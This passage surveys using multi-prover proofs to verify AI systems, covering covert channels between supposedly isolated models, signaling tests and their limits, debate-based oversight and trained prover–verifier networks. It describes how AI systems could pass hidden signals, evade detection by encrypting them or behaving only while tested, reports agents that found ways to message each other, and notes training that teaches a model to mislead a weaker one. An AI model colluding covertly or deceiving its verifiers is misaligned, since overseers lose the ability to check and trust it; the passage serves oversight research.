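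Correlated errors affect voting to varying degrees. For a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Voting among repeated samples of one model can be worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests how well models check mathematical solutions, it lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score on one measure from 76 to 32 percent. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), however, argues that agreement among independently trained models can pick out correct answers better than process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. It attributes this to the models' errors being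 sufficiently uncorrelated, which a user would have to measure for the task at hand.

### Ways for a signal to get through

Multi-prover proofs don't need independent errors, but they do need isolation, and AI systems that seem separate may be connected in several ways.

The simplest way for signals to pass between provers is a shared context. If the verifier puts both questions into one conversation, it has a single prover that sees everything. The same happens if two systems read and update a common memory file while they are answering.

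Shared tools can also pass information between AI systems. Two systems that can write to the same folder, database or web page can leave each other messages. A tool might also leak information without storing a message. For example, if a search service answers repeated searches faster, one system can tell from the delay whether the other has already run the same search.

The verifier may itself carry a signal between the provers, as in the protocol of Crépeau and Yang, where it passes one prover's reply to the other. The same happens when someone asks a second model to comment on the first model's answer, or when a program uses the first model's answer to choose the second model's question.

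A single bit of communication can break the triangle game, so a narrow channel can be as harmful as a wide one. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages.

For a repeated one-round check, operators have to close the channels between the AI systems only while a question is awaiting an answer. They can't rely on the speed of light to isolate systems that take a second to answer, because light can travel between any two points on Earth in less time than that. Soundness against no-signaling provers doesn't cover provers with an open channel, because those provers can send real signals.

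### Testing for signals

A tester can apply the definition of no-signaling directly by asking one system the same question many times, varying the question to the other, and seeing whether the first system's answers change. For a fair comparison, the tester should restart both systems and choose the second system's question at random for every trial.

Suppose the first system says yes with probability $p_1$ when the second receives one question, and $p_2$ when it receives another. The standard formula for the number of trials needed with each question is

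$$n \approx \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}.$$

The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the shift:

| Shift in the first system's chance of saying yes | Trials with each question |
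| --- | --- |
| 50% to 60% | about 390 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,570 |
| 50% to 51% | about 39,000 |

Passing the test gives no evidence about questions the tester didn't try. If each system could receive any of 1,000 questions, there would be a million question pairs. At 1,570 trials per pair, the test would need about 1.6 billion. It would also need a stricter threshold, because at 5 percent one comparison in twenty raises a false alarm. For 100 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 percent each keeps the overall risk near 5 percent, but raises the number of trials per comparison from 1,570 to about 3,730.

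Long answers are harder to test for signals than yes-or-no answers. The tester has to choose what to compare, such as the length of the answer or the words in it, and could miss a signal carried some other way. No efficient tester could detect an encrypted signal without the key. With three or more systems, the tester must also compare joint answers, because the no-signaling definition covers groups of systems. A system that recognises the test could also send no signals until the test is over.

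Even a perfect pass on a test for signaling would not show that the systems are local, because two systems with a hidden one-bit channel could imitate a Popescu–Rohrlich box and still pass. If such a test is the only evidence that AI systems are isolated, it can support relying on a protocol that is sound against no-signaling provers. Relying on a protocol that is sound only against local provers requires a further assumption.

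The CHSH game can sometimes expose a communication channel between two AI systems. Ordinary computers share no entanglement, so if two of them win significantly more than 75 percent of the time, they must be communicating. But systems can hide the channel by keeping their win rate at or below 75 percent.

### Claims without a formal specification

The theorems apply to claims that can be stated exactly, such as the output of a program or the existence of a colouring, but not to claims like "this plan is safe" or "this summary is fair". Having a person judge some of the steps would not work with the best-known multi-prover proofs, because they check polynomials at points outside the original grid, and those points don't correspond to any question one could ask a person.

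In proposals for overseeing AI through debate, two systems argue opposite sides and the judge is asked ordinary questions, which avoids this problem. UK AISI asks whether results or techniques from multi-prover proofs could improve a recent version of debate, which suggests that the connection has not yet been made. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and considers proofs with a single prover instead. It notes that earlier results on such proofs do not apply directly to AI safety.

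Running a language model is an exactly specified computation, so a delegation scheme could in principle prove that a particular model produced a particular text from a given prompt and random seed. A client could use this proof to check that a provider had not substituted a cheaper model, but not to check whether the text is true.

### The cost of encrypted questions

A client who doesn't control the machines may want to use encryption instead of isolation, but for language models this takes a lot of computing resources. *Cachemir* (2026) runs models of up to 8 billion parameters under fully homomorphic encryption on a server with one A100 graphics processor. Its ciphertexts hold $2^{15}$ numbers each. In this type of scheme, a ciphertext consists of two polynomials, here each with $2^{16}$ coefficients of up to 1,763 bits. A ciphertext therefore takes up as much as 29 megabytes, about 440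 times the space the same numbers take up unencrypted at 16 bits each.

More hardware doesn't always make a system faster. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, was slower on eight RTX 5090 graphics processors than on four in every benchmark tested, because the links between the processors were too slow. The TurboFHE system plans how to divide the work to suit the hardware.

Both projects use encryption to keep a user's data private. To separate $k$ provers this way, a machine would need $k$ encrypted runs, and it would have to compute the answers of a formal proof as well as run the model. Two unencrypted copies on separate machines need only two ordinary runs, and they support stronger proofs if the isolation holds. Encryption is therefore worth considering mainly when the client cannot enforce isolation.

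### Training models as provers

Hammond and Adam-Day train neural networks to act as both the verifier and the provers, whereas in a classical proof system a mathematician designs the verifier's questions. In their two-prover protocol, the verifier can question each prover through a separate channel, and neither prover sees the other's messages.

Valid multi-prover proofs provably correspond to certain equilibria of this game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers then choose their best joint response. In the theorem, the verifier aims to minimise its error on the worst possible input. Training normally minimises average error on a set of examples, and the two goals coincide only under further conditions.

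Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocol on two tasks. In the first, the networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten nodes each were the same up to relabelling. A verifier with one prover learned to do this almost perfectly, but a verifier with two provers did not improve. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the simple strategy for this problem, picking a node in one graph and asking for its counterpart in the other, is harder to learn with several provers.

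The second task was to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language. Hammond and Adam-Day took correct programs and had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into some of them. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The models trained for eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had reached the right verdict. Both the one-prover and the two-prover protocol improved accuracy by about 11 percent over a verifier trained alone. The second prover helped more on the hardest cases. Over ten runs on each test program, the two-prover protocol had the smallest share of programs that the verifier misjudged every time.

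This is a better measure of worst-case error than average accuracy, but it covers only the programs in the test set and the provers this training produced. Soundness would require the verifier to resist every pair of isolated provers, including ones trained later to exploit its weaknesses. Hammond and Adam-Day say their methods should not be taken as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that the training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it might use on people.
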